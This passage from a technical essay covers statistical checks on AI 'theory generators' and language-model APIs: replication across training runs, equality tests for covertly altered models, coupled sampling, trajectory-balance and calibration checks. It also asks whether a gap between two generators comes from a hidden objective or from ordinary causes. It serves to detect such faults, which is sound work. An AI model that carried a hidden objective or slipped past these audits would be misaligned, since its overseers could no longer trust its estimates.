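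A perfect sampler's average should fall inside the interval nearly every time. Nam and colleagues conclude that the approximation is very good and that its errors are statistically significant. Both can be true because, with 100,000 samples, the intervals are so narrow that even a small error puts the average outside them. A test with a margin would have assessed whether the errors were large enough to change any conclusion about which units the network needs.

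The published comparison also uses a single training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. More samples from that model would give a more precise estimate of its error, but would not show whether a model from another training run would have the same error.

### Training runs as the unit of replication

Suppose that someone trains a generator several times, changing only the random seed, and that the probability of a hypothesis averages 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. Two such runs typically differ by about 4 percentage points. With a million samples from each, the standard error of their difference is only 0.0006, so a test of equality would detect a difference about 98 per cent of the time. The difference would be real, but it would not show that either run was abnormal, because changing the seed normally produces differences of this size.

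A million samples from each of two generators measure the gap between those two generators very precisely, but they come from only two training runs, so they give almost no information about how large such gaps normally are. To estimate that, an experiment has to repeat the training run itself, making the run the unit of replication. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) states this rule. It treats saved versions of a model from the same run as repeated measurements of that run and calculates its standard errors accordingly.

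Variation between training runs can exceed the sampling error that evaluators usually report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes rerunning one method for adapting a language model with only the seed changed, and the results varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error. Few developers can afford to train a large model many times, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates noise from a single run, using the fluctuation among its last few saved versions. This substitute would be risky for theory generators, because if a run misses a peak early in training, all its later versions may miss it too.

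A better design has two levels. Suppose that evaluators suspect one data source of introducing a bias. They train R generators with the source and R without it, each from its own random starting point, and draw n samples from every generator. If τ is the standard deviation between runs, the variance of a group's average probability is

τ²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rn).

More samples per run reduce only the second term, while more runs reduce both. With τ = 0.03 and p = 0.30, one run with a million samples gives a standard error of 0.030. Ten runs with 1,000 samples each give 0.011.

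The same idea extends to other sources of variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared game-playing agents with and without memory, using 30 training seeds per design. It separated four sources of variance: the seed, the game map, some seeds doing better on particular maps, and the noise in each evaluation. For theory generators, different datasets would take the place of the maps. A training method might miss peaks only on some datasets, and repeating the experiment on a single dataset could not reveal this.

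To test whether the two groups differ, one can shuffle the group labels among whole runs. Shuffling individual samples would treat samples from the same run as independent evidence about the training method. Suppose four runs with the suspect source give "the drug is harmful" probabilities of 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.14, and four runs without it give 0.19, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.22. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two labeled groups of four. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped produce a gap this large, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

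The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be:

| Runs per group | Ways to divide the runs | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With fewer than four runs per group, this test cannot reach significance at the 5 per cent level, however many samples each run supplies. Testing 90 hypotheses with a Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to eight runs per group. Four can still be enough with a different correction, which records the largest gap across all the hypotheses in each shuffle and compares the largest observed gap with those values.

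A comparison can have enough runs to reach the 5 per cent level when the groups separate clearly, yet too few to detect a smaller difference reliably. If the groups' true averages differ by only one between-run standard deviation, even a t-test, which assumes normally distributed variation, needs about 17 runs per group for 80 per cent power.

To test whether one particular generator is unusual, such as the one a company plans to deploy, evaluators could train reference generators with the same method and check whether the deployed one is further from the rest than any of the others. With R reference runs, an ordinary run has a 1/(R + 1) chance of being the most extreme, so reaching the 5 per cent level takes 19 reference runs. If that is too expensive, evaluators can still measure the gap between two generators and decide whether it is large enough to matter, but they can't say whether the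 gap is unusual.

### Model Equality Testing

Researchers already use two-sample tests to check language models available only through a company's online service. A provider that claims to run a particular model may have quantized it to save money or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-generated. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared samples from such a service with samples from the published model. Comparing theory generators is a similar problem because the number of possible texts is enormous and exact repeats are rare.

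They used an MMD test with a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token (a word or part of a word). In their main simulations, models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia by up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten samples per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against several kinds of quantization and watermarking. It beat a test based on exact matches and two standard tests for discrete distributions. But it had little power to distinguish models running at full 32-bit precision from the same models at 16 bits. It detected that a model had been trained further more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when that training used computer code and the test passages came from Wikipedia.

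Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine providers in the summer of 2024. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of the published model. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services differed from the published model as much as a different language model would.

Later studies found limits to the method. When Cai and colleagues applied it to smaller models with 8-bit quantization, its power stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent, the rate at which it would flag an unchanged model. A dishonest provider could also recognise repeated test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this weakness with a test that needs just one response per prompt, so it can use prompts that look like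 ordinary traffic.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cut the cost by searching for prompts that leave a model almost evenly split between two possible first tokens. If the model always outputs its most probable token, a tiny change in its weights can then change its answer. Their method was at least as accurate as Model Equality Testing, at about one thirtieth of the cost. They found suitable prompts for roughly three quarters of 131 services. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. The provider's public records confirmed one of these changes.

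The method could detect even a single step of additional training fairly reliably. This sensitivity helps a customer who wants to know about any change at all, but with theory generators the method would mostly detect harmless differences between runs.

*API-TAIL* (2026) shows that the same problem affects audits of honest providers. Providers choose their own sampling settings and add their own instructions, often without documenting them, so their outputs differ even when they all run the genuine model. The paper therefore sets its thresholds using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations instead of one. Under this stricter standard, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test had zero power against a provider that answered 10 per cent of 200 requests with a different model. The paper's own method first adjusts for shifts shared by all responses, then counts individual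 responses that remain very improbable under the claimed model. Its power against the main substitute models ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, and it flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7 per cent of the time.

For theory generators, a set of ordinary training runs takes the place of the legitimate configurations. A threshold that allows for variation among these runs will miss some differences that a test of exact equality would detect. *API-TAIL* suggests looking for features that ordinary variation rarely produces, which can recover some of the lost statistical power.

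### Sharing random numbers between generators

Much of the cost of sampling comes from luck. One generator may happen to output theory A unusually often while the other outputs it unusually rarely. Coupled sampling reduces this noise by giving both generators the same random numbers. Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, do this with the Gumbel-max method. For each option i, a program draws a random number gᵢ from a fixed bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and the model outputs the option with the highest value of

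log pᵢ + gᵢ.

Each option is then chosen with its intended probability pᵢ. If two models use the same gᵢ, each keeps its own distribution, but their outputs tend to match.

Two copies of G1 agree 38 per cent of the time with independent random numbers and always agree with shared ones. G1 and G2 agree 29 per cent of the time with independent numbers and 63 per cent with shared ones. No method could make them agree more than 70 per cent of the time. So if two generators each choose a whole theory in one step, a single disagreement under shared numbers proves that their distributions differ, but not by how much.

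The benefit is greatest for small gaps. For scores X and Y from the two generators,

variance of X − Y with independent numbers = variance with shared numbers + 2 × covariance with shared numbers.

If the shared numbers tend to make both scores high or low together, the covariance is positive and the estimated difference becomes more precise. Suppose two generators answer a yes/no question in one step and say yes with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.29. They give different answers 42 per cent of the time with independent numbers, but only 1 per cent of the time with shared numbers, and in those cases the first always says yes and the second no. Detecting the gap then takes about 800 pairs of samples, compared with 33,000 samples from each generator with independent numbers.

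Savings in practice are smaller. When Benz and colleagues compared language models on multiple-choice questions, coupling cut the number of samples needed by 40 per cent for one pair of models and by up to 75 per cent for very similar ones, but made essentially no difference for very different ones. Coupling can also reduce the work of judging the outputs, because matching outputs cancel out of the difference between two models and don't need to be scored (*Scoring What Matters*, 2026). This could help if deciding what each theory implies is slow or expensive. *DiFR* (2025) uses shared random numbers to check whether a provider runs the model it claims, by measuring how far each token is from the one the verifier would have drawn.

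How often the generators agree depends on how they use the shared numbers. A common alternative to Gumbel-max lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a single random number falls. G1 then outputs theory B for numbers from 0.5 to 0.8, and G2 outputs it for numbers from 0.2 to 0.5. The two generators never output B together, although both give it a probability of 0.3, and they agree only 40 per cent of the time overall. This happens because changing the probability of an early option moves the boundaries of all the later ones, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains.

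Sharing random numbers between two generators is harder when they build theories step by step. Once the generators add different arrows, their partial graphs differ, and they may no longer use the same random number for the same decision. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulations of epidemics, where one extra infection uses up random numbers meant for later events, so all the later events get the wrong numbers. The remedy is to tie each random number to a particular event instead of its place in a sequence. A generator of causal graphs could use a separate number for each possible arrow at each step.

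Even then, two perfectly trained GFlowNets may produce different graphs from the same random numbers. Training fixes the total probability of all the routes to a graph, but it may not fix how that probability is divided among them, so one network may tend to add X→Y first and the other last. Coupling also requires access to the generators' sampling process and a common set of options at each step, so it doesn't apply directly to a pair where one builds graphs and the other writes text.

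Coupled samples still give correct estimates of each generator's marginal probabilities, but they change any statistic that depends on how often the two outputs match. The squared distance calculation, for example, assumes independent samples. Two coupled copies of G1 never differ, so the earlier subtraction would give 0 − 0.62 − 0.62 = −1.24 instead of zero. Benz and colleagues found a related effect when ranking models by which of two gives the better answer. A language model and its 8-bit version tied for first place when they used independent random numbers, but the original ranked first alone when they shared random numbers.

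## Checking each generator against the posterior it was trained to match

Comparing two generators shows how far apart they are but not which is wrong, so an evaluator can often learn more by checking each generator against the posterior. Deleu could do this directly for five-variable graphs by scoring every one, but ten variables allow far too many graphs to score.

For any single theory T, the score R(T), its prior times its likelihood, is often easy to compute. Turning scores into probabilities means dividing by Z, the sum of all the scores, which is hard to compute. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, identify the size of this sum as one obstacle to sampling and the isolation of the peaks as another. A simple check does not require Z, but it can fail when the peaks are isolated.

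### A ratio that should be the same for every theory

Let q(T) be the probability that a generator outputs T. For a faithful generator, q(T) = R(T)/Z, and therefore

log q(T) − log R(T) = −log Z.

The right-hand side is the same for every theory. An evaluator can compute the left-hand side for a few hundred theories and see whether it stays constant. Equivalently, R(T)/q(T) should always equal the same total. If theories A, B and C have scores of 5, 3 and 2, that total is 10:

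| Generator | Probabilities of A, B and C | R/q for A | R/q for B | R/q for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (faithful) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| G2 (biased) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 4 |

G2 fails the check on its own samples alone, so finding its bias doesn't require a second generator. The ratios can also correct the bias. Weighting each of G2's samples in proportion to its R/q lowers the estimated risk of serious harm in the drug example from 46 per cent to the correct 19 per cent.

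The check can also find errors that every training run shares. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies generators built on graph neural networks, which can't distinguish certain additions to a graph and so must give them equal probability. In one experiment, two such additions led to graphs with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and a standard generator gave each graph a probability of one half throughout training. Any number of generators with this design would give the same wrong probabilities, but the ratio of score to probability would be 0.2 for one graph and 1.8 for the other. The problem disappeared when the network also took as input the graph that each addition would produce.

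### Theories with many construction routes

For a GFlowNet, the constant ratio follows from a condition called trajectory balance, which Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned into a training objective. A route τ is a sequence of additions that ends in a finished theory T. Its forward probability F(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the generator gives to the steps. The condition also uses a backward rule, which starts from T and removes one piece at a time at random. B(τ | T) is the probability that this rule retraces τ. Trajectory balance requires

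Z × F(τ) = R(T) × B(τ | T)

for every route. Now add up both sides over all the routes to T. The forward probabilities add up to q(T), and the backward probabilities add up to one because the rule must follow some route. This leaves Z × q(T) = R(T), which is the constant ratio.

Suppose theory C is a graph with two arrows, which the generator can add in either order, and the backward rule is equally likely to remove either arrow first. Each order must then have a forward probability of 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1, and the two orders add up to C's correct probability of 0.2.

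A graph with ten arrows has about 3.6 million orders, too many to add up for every theory in a check. da Silva and colleagues use the formula

q(T) = average of F(τ)/B(τ | T),

where the average is over routes drawn from the backward rule. If the two orders of C had forward probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, the ratios would be 0.3 and 0.1, and their average would again be 0.2. Each route violates trajectory balance in this case, but the generator still outputs C as often as it should. An evaluator who cares only about the finished theories should therefore check q(T) and not the separate routes.

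Sampling too few routes can make a correct generator look wrong. With only one sampled route to C, the estimate of q(C) is either 0.3 or 0.1, and its logarithm averages log 0.17 instead of log 0.2. This error always lowers the average logarithm, which makes theories look rarer than they are, and it shrinks as the number of sampled routes grows. A generator that writes text from left to right has only one possible route to each text, so the text's probability can be computed exactly.

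### A generator that never found theory C

Let G3 be a generator that never found C during training. It outputs A and B in the correct proportion of 5 to 3, so its probabilities for A, B and C are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The ratio R/q is 5/0.625 = 8 for A and 3/0.375 = 8 for B. The log ratio is therefore constant on every sample G3 can produce, and G3 passes the check even though its samples give a 1 per cent risk of serious harm from the drug instead of 19 per cent.

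Samples from G1 reveal the fault because about 20 per cent of them are C, to which G3 gives a probability of zero, making the ratio infinite. A real network would more likely give C a tiny probability, such as one in a million. The ratio for C would then be 2 million, against 8 for the other theories. Twenty samples from G1 have a 99 per cent chance of including C.

G1 and G3 also imply different totals, 10 and 8, a log difference of ln 10 − ln 8 = 0.22. If a generator's ratio is constant on its own samples, the total it implies is the sum of the scores of the theories it can produce, which is at most Z. So when two generators both pass on their own samples but imply different totals, the one with the lower total must be missing at least one theory. An evaluator who compared only the generators' probabilities would see that G1 outputs C and G3 doesn't, but couldn't tell which generator was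 wrong.

The size of the gap gives the missed share of the posterior. Missing a share s lowers the log of the total by −ln(1 − s), which is 0.22 for 20 per cent and 0.01 for 1 per cent. Trajectory-balance training already estimates log Z, so comparing two runs' estimates takes almost no extra computation.

However, matching totals don't prove that two generators agree. A generator that always outputs A implies a total of 5. So does one that outputs only B and C, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, although the two generators share no theories. A full check computes each generator's probabilities for the other's samples, but it still can't detect a theory that both have missed.

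The Pareto-k diagnostic, a common check on weighted samples, has the same weakness. The ratios R/q are called importance weights, and their average over a generator's samples estimates Z. The diagnostic fits a curve to the largest weights to estimate how heavy the tail of their distribution is. A k above about 0.7 is a warning that a few huge weights dominate and that the weighted averages are unreliable. But if G3 gives C a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples have a 99 per cent chance of containing no C. Every weight in the sample is then almost exactly 8, so the diagnostic detects no heavy tail.

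### What a small training loss guarantees

The trajectory-balance loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the condition. A generator samples correctly if this loss is zero on every route. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) points out that a small loss, or a loss measured only on sampled routes, does not guarantee correct sampling. Training usually samples routes from the generator itself or from a more random version of it.

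G3 misses a fifth of the posterior, yet its average loss makes its training appear successful. If G3 gives C a probability of one in a million, and C has a single route, the loss on that route is about 154. But the route comes up only once in a million samples, so it adds just 0.00015 to the average loss.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, worked out what a small but non-zero loss does guarantee. They measure the error with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence,

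D = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the posterior probability of theory i and qᵢ is the generator's. D is 0.55 for G2. For trajectory balance, their bound is

D ≤ c√(κL),

where L is the average loss on the training samples and c is the sum, over all routes, of the absolute differences between the generator's probabilities and the target's. The coverage factor κ measures how badly the training samples neglect the routes on which the generator is wrong. To find it, one divides each route's share of the total difference by its share of the training samples and takes the largest result.

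For G3, the probabilities of A, B and C are off by 0.125, 0.075 and 0.2, so c is 0.4. C accounts for half of this difference but only a millionth of the samples, so κ is 500,000. The bound on D is 3.5, and its true value is 2.5. With the best possible coverage, κ = 1, the same average loss would guarantee that D is below 0.03.

The theorem explains why a small loss can be good evidence of accuracy in some cases but worthless in others. Evaluators can't use it to determine which case applies, because computing κ requires knowing where the generator is wrong. If training never samples C, κ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) uses a similar ratio. It finds that the number of samples needed for accurate training grows with the largest ratio of a route's target probability to its sampling probability, though Yu's loss functions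 differ from the usual squared logarithms.

Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, offer a certificate that evaluators can compute from samples. It bounds the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.2 for G3. An evaluator draws m routes from the true posterior and the backward rule, and n routes from the generator. If the two sides of trajectory balance differ by at most d in logarithms on all of them, then with confidence 1 − 2α the distance is at most

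e^(2d) − 1 + ln(1/α)/m + ln(1/α)/n.

With d = 0.05, 1,000 routes from each source and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.11. The number of possible theories doesn't appear in the formula, so the certificate would need no more routes for twenty variables than for five.

However, it needs samples from the posterior, which the generator was supposed to provide. Lei and colleagues also prove a version for a chosen subset of theories, but it certifies only the relative probabilities within that subset. For example, G3 has no error on the subset of A and B. Samples from an independently trained generator are a natural substitute, but the certificate then holds only as far as that generator covers the posterior.

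A large imbalance can also be harmless. Lei and colleagues describe a generator that is accurate on all but one of a huge number of equally good theories. The loss on that theory can be arbitrarily large while the total variation distance stays close to zero. If the posterior gives a theory a probability of one in a million and a generator gives it one in a trillion, the log ratio is off by 13.8, but even an accurate generator would rarely sample that theory. When a theory fails the check, the evaluator should compare its score with those of common theories to see how much probability is missing.

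### Checks on a chosen set of theories

da Silva and colleagues propose a measure called flow consistency in subgraphs, which also avoids computing Z. It takes a random subset of theories, rescales both the generator's probabilities and the scores so that they add up to one within the subset, and computes the total variation distance between them. The measure is the average of this distance over many subsets. Provided that every subset of the chosen size can come up, it is zero only for a perfect generator.

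Here are the distances for G3 with subsets of two theories:

| Subset | G3, rescaled | Scores, rescaled | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0 |
| A and C | 1, 0 | 0.714, 0.286 | 0.29 |
| B and C | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.40 |

If all three subsets are equally likely, the average is 0.23, close to the true distance of 0.2. If the subsets come from G3's own samples, they never include C, so the average is zero. In their implementation, da Silva and colleagues take the subsets from batches of objects that a fixed policy generates. For a theory generator, where the subsets come from matters more than how many there are, and a second training run is a good source.

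On problems small enough for the true distance to be computed, the measure's rank correlation with that distance was 0.99 when the generators built sets and 0.90 when they built sequences. The measure was also up to a thousand times faster to compute than the true distance.

Several popular measures did much worse. One, which researchers call accuracy, divides the average score of a generator's samples by the average score under the target distribution and counts anything above one as 100 per cent. The average score under the posterior is 3.8 for theories A, B and C. G3's samples average 4.25, and a generator that always outputs A averages 5, so both get full marks. da Silva and colleagues found the same effect in practice with two training methods, which they had altered in a way that provably allows the wrong distribution:

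| Task | Altered methods | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100 per cent | 93.7 per cent |
| Sets with repeats | 100 per cent | 81.4 per cent |
| DNA sequences | 100 per cent | 97.0 per cent |

The altered methods also found more high-scoring objects during training on the first two tasks. Only flow consistency in subgraphs correctly showed that trajectory balance came closest to the target.

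Developers also test generators on a held-out set of objects with known scores. Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) interviewed GFlowNet researchers in Montréal and describe the usual procedure in *GFlowState*. The developer estimates each object's probability from several backward routes, then calculates the correlation between the log probabilities and the log scores. The set should cover the whole range of scores, not just the best objects, because a generator may produce poor ones too often.

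Correlation is a weak summary here as well. A generator whose probabilities are proportional to the square of the scores would output A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, but the correlation would still be 1. On a plot of log probability against log score, this generator's points would lie on a line with a slope of 2, when the slope should be 1.

The source of the held-out theories determines what the test can find. Besides another training run, they could come from an older sampling method started at many different points, or from the scientific literature. A single theory can be enough to reveal a failure. If a published theory scores 40 per cent as high as A, a faithful generator outputs it 40 per cent as often as A. A generator that almost never outputs it has missed an important theory.

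### Simulation-based calibration

Another source of theories is the prior. Simulation-based calibration, which *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced in its present form, tests a generator on invented problems whose true answer the evaluator knows. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, extended it to discrete objects such as causal graphs. Their version has four steps:

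1. Draw a theory from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate a dataset from that theory.
3. Run the generator M times on the simulated data.
4. Choose a quantity, such as the number of arrows, and count how many of the M samples have a lower value than the true theory, placing the true theory at random among any samples that tie with it.

The count is the true theory's rank. If the generator is faithful, every rank from 0 to M is equally common over many simulated datasets. This is because, among all the simulations that produce a given dataset, the true theories follow the posterior for that dataset. The true theory and the generator's M samples are therefore M + 1 draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to come in any position.

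This check can expose a missed peak without a second generator, because the true theories don't come from the generator under test. Suppose that theories like C are true in 20 per cent of the simulations and the generator never outputs them. Let the quantity be 1 for such theories and 0 for all others, and let M be 9. Whenever a theory like C is true, it gets the top rank. In the other simulations everything ties, so the ranks are evenly spread. The top rank therefore comes up 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

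The errors this method can catch depend heavily on which quantities are ranked. If a generator ignores the data and samples from the prior, any quantity that depends only on the theory will have uniform ranks, because the true theory also comes from the prior. Until the work of Modrák and colleagues, researchers widely believed that the method could never catch such a generator. Modrák and colleagues recommend also ranking the likelihood of the simulated data. The true theory usually fits its own data much better than random theories from the prior do, so its rank is too often near the top. They prove that quantities that depend on the data can in principle reveal any error, but a fixed list of quantities is not guaranteed to do so. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which ran 999 simulations, cautions that uniform ranks for each parameter separately can hide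 errors in how the parameters combine.

The method requires simulating data but not computing likelihoods, so it can work where the log-ratio check can't. A network that takes the dataset as an input only has to be rerun on each simulated dataset, but one trained for a single dataset, like DAG-GFlowNet, has to be retrained each time. A failure may come from the generator, the simulator or a mismatch between the priors they use, and the method doesn't show which.

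Passing the test doesn't show that the generator is correct on the dataset scientists have. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, and the test also averages over the prior. Suppose the generator from the last example makes its mistake on only one dataset in 200. The top rank then comes up 10.09 per cent of the time instead of 10. With 1,000 simulations, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, so the test has almost no chance of detecting the mistake. The real dataset may be one that the generator gets wrong, or it may be unlike anything the prior usually produces.

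*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to a particular dataset. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the procedure. The evaluator draws the true theories from the approximate posterior for the real data instead of from the prior, and simulates a dataset from each one. The generator then samples theories given the real and simulated data together. The ranks should again be uniform.

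This version concentrates on the right dataset, but like the log-ratio check, it can fail to detect that a generator omits a theory. If G3 supplies the true theories, they are always A or B. If G3 also leaves out C when given the extra data, it is indistinguishable from a faithful generator whose prior rules out C, and the ranks are uniform. Drawing the true theories from G1 instead would make C the true theory in about 20 per cent of the simulations, and G3 would fail the check.

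### When a network estimates the likelihood

Most of these checks assume that the score is correct. For small causal graphs with a standard statistical model, a short program can compute the score exactly. But a Scientist AI would have to score theories about medicine or climate. Nobody has an exact formula for scoring those, so a trained network may have to estimate the likelihood. As noted earlier, such estimates tend to be too low for theories whose predictions take a lot of computation.

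Suppose the network underestimates the likelihood of C by a factor of ten. The scores become 5, 3 and 0.2, and a generator that matches them perfectly outputs C only 2.4 per cent of the time. It puts the risk of serious harm at about 3 per cent instead of 19. All generators trained on these scores have the same target, so those that match it perfectly have constant log ratios on each other's samples, implied totals of 8.2, and the same probabilities.

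The 2026 design doesn't provide an outside reference either, since the Predictor itself judges the Explainer's statements. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor's training removes inconsistencies between its answers, and an evaluator can test for those that remain. For example, the probability of x times the probability of y given x should equal the probability of y times the probability of x given y. But every probability distribution satisfies this rule, so a Predictor can satisfy it everywhere and still underestimate the probability of harm.

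Simulation-based calibration can detect a biased likelihood if the simulated data come from a laboratory model or a program that doesn't use the likelihood network. If the same network also generates the data, its bias affects both the data and the posterior, so the ranks can still be uniform. Another option is to train a separate likelihood network for each generator, so that errors specific to one network appear as differences between the generators. Errors that all the networks learn from the same training data would still go undetected.

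## Why generators without hidden goals still disagree

Suppose one generator estimates a drug's risk of serious harm at 19 per cent and another estimates it at 46, a gap too large to be sampling error. A hidden objective could cause this gap, but so could several ordinary causes. Some questions have more than one correct answer, so two flawless systems can answer them differently. Two teams may also have trained their generators towards different posteriors without realising it, or training may have stopped before the generators reached the posterior.

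### Impossible conditions

The probability of y given x is P(x and y)/P(x). If x is impossible, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a unique target for their Predictor only when the condition and the data together have positive probability under the prior.

Causal models that forbid loops give zero probability to "X switches on Y and Y switches on X". One Predictor could give a 5 per cent chance that a drug causes harm if both links exist, and another could give 95 per cent. Both answers obey the product rule, P(x and y) = P(x) × P(y | x), because zero times anything is zero. Training that only removes violations of this rule therefore need not change either answer.

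If the condition x is very improbable, P(y given x) is defined, but a generator's answer can be almost as unreliable as when x has probability zero. When x has a probability of one in a billion, moving the answer from 5 to 95 per cent changes P(x and y) by less than one in a billion, and few training methods would be sensitive to a difference that small. Evaluators should first ask each generator how probable x is, and set the comparison aside if both answers are near zero.

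A conditional probability can look undefined just because a generator misses a peak of the posterior. The posterior gives theory C a probability of 0.2, but G3 never outputs C, so its samples can't be used to estimate probabilities conditional on C. If one generator assigns a condition zero probability and the other doesn't, they differ on the probability of the condition itself, which is what to investigate.

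### Predictions that make themselves true

Releasing a forecast can change the outcome. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Bengio and colleagues call a released prediction q consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where "do" marks something that an outside action sets. In words, the Predictor Q would still give the probability q after allowing for the effect of releasing it. A question can have several consistent values, or none.

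Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The chance of a step to the right equals the released prediction, except that it never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4. A prediction of 0.9 is wrong, because the true chance is then 0.75, but any prediction between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes correct when it is released. A system that always releases 0.3 and one that always releases 0.7 are therefore both perfectly calibrated, even though after 100 steps the first system's marker is on average 40 places left of its starting point and the second's is 40 places right.

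The proposed solution treats the released value as an intervention. The Predictor learns to answer questions such as "How likely is a step to the right if the system releases 0.6?" The only correct answer is 0.6, and for a release of 0.9 it is 0.75. These answers don't depend on which value the system eventually releases, so the posterior remains unique. The question "How likely is a step to the right?", with no release specified, also has only one answer in this example. Every possible release has the same prior probability, so the answer is the average of the resulting chances, which is exactly 1/2.

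The scaffold, the ordinary program that surrounds the Predictor, then chooses what to release. It has to follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the consistent value with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no value is consistent, it can release the one that comes closest. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50 per cent, and crowd onto it otherwise. The real chance of a jam is 10 per cent if they avoid the road and 90 per cent if they crowd onto it. The best forecast is about 50 per cent, which is wrong by 40 percentage points.

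Two systems with identical Predictors can release 0.3 and 0.7 because their scaffolds break ties differently. Comparing the released values would make this look like a difference in belief. It is better to compare the Predictors' answers to a question that states the released value. The scaffold's rule needs a separate check, because a system that releases 0.75 when the marker is left of a chosen spot and 0.25 when it is to the right will steer the marker to that spot even if all its forecasts are calibrated.

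### Different explanations with the same average

Explainers in the 2026 design can differ completely without affecting the answer. Suppose one Explainer proposes the statement "the drug blocks a liver enzyme". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.2, and puts the risk of harm at 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The average is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

Another Explainer proposes "the drug builds up in patients with weak kidneys". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3, with a risk of 0.45 if it is true and 0.15 if it is false. The average is

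0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.24.

The two explanations have nothing in common, but each average is the total probability of harm. A Predictor whose probabilities are consistent with each other must therefore get the same figure from both.

In practice the system estimates the average by sampling, which adds noise. If it samples only ten truth values for each statement, the standard errors are about 0.09 and 0.04, and the two answers will typically differ by about 10 percentage points. More samples shrink this gap toward zero. If the exact averages also differ, the Predictor's probabilities are inconsistent, which is an approximation error.

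### Different priors and different data

Two generators share a target only if they have the same prior and the same data, and the prior depends on the language for writing theories down. In the language used so far, theory C takes three more bits than A. Suppose a second team's language has a short word for one of C's concepts, so that C takes only one more bit than A. C's prior is then four times as large relative to the others, and the posterior becomes

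| Theory | Posterior in the first language | Posterior in the second language |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A perfect generator trained with the second language assigns serious harm a risk of about 46 per cent, the same as the biased generator G2. An evaluator who looked only at this risk could not tell whether a generator was biased or had been trained with a different language.

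More data can reveal the difference. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of C against A by the ratio of their likelihoods. That ratio is the same for both teams, so it cancels when one compares their odds:

(odds of C against A for team 2) ÷ (odds of C against A for team 1) = 4,

whatever the data. If an experiment's result is a hundred times less probable under C than under A or B, the two probabilities of C fall to about 1 per cent and 0.25 per cent. The gap in probability almost disappears, but the odds still differ by a factor of four. If retraining on several datasets always leaves the same factor, a difference in the prior is a likely cause. A generator that has missed C would instead give it odds close to zero each time.

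The data can differ even when both teams start from the same documents. In the 2026 design, a preparatory step records measurements and proofs as facts, but records most text as claims that somebody made. For example, Bengio and colleagues say the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards should be recorded only as something the society said. They expect this step to make occasional mistakes. If one team's program records a manufacturer's sentence "the drug is safe" as a fact and another team's records it as the manufacturer's claim, the two Predictors will rightly give different risks, because only the second team's data leave open the possibility that the manufacturer is wrong.

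A team may also define a causal question that observations can't settle. Bengio and colleagues note that their models can't distinguish "mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds" from the reverse. Two generators may favour opposite causal directions because of a trivial difference in how their languages express them, and no experiment will make them agree.

### Missed peaks and limited computation

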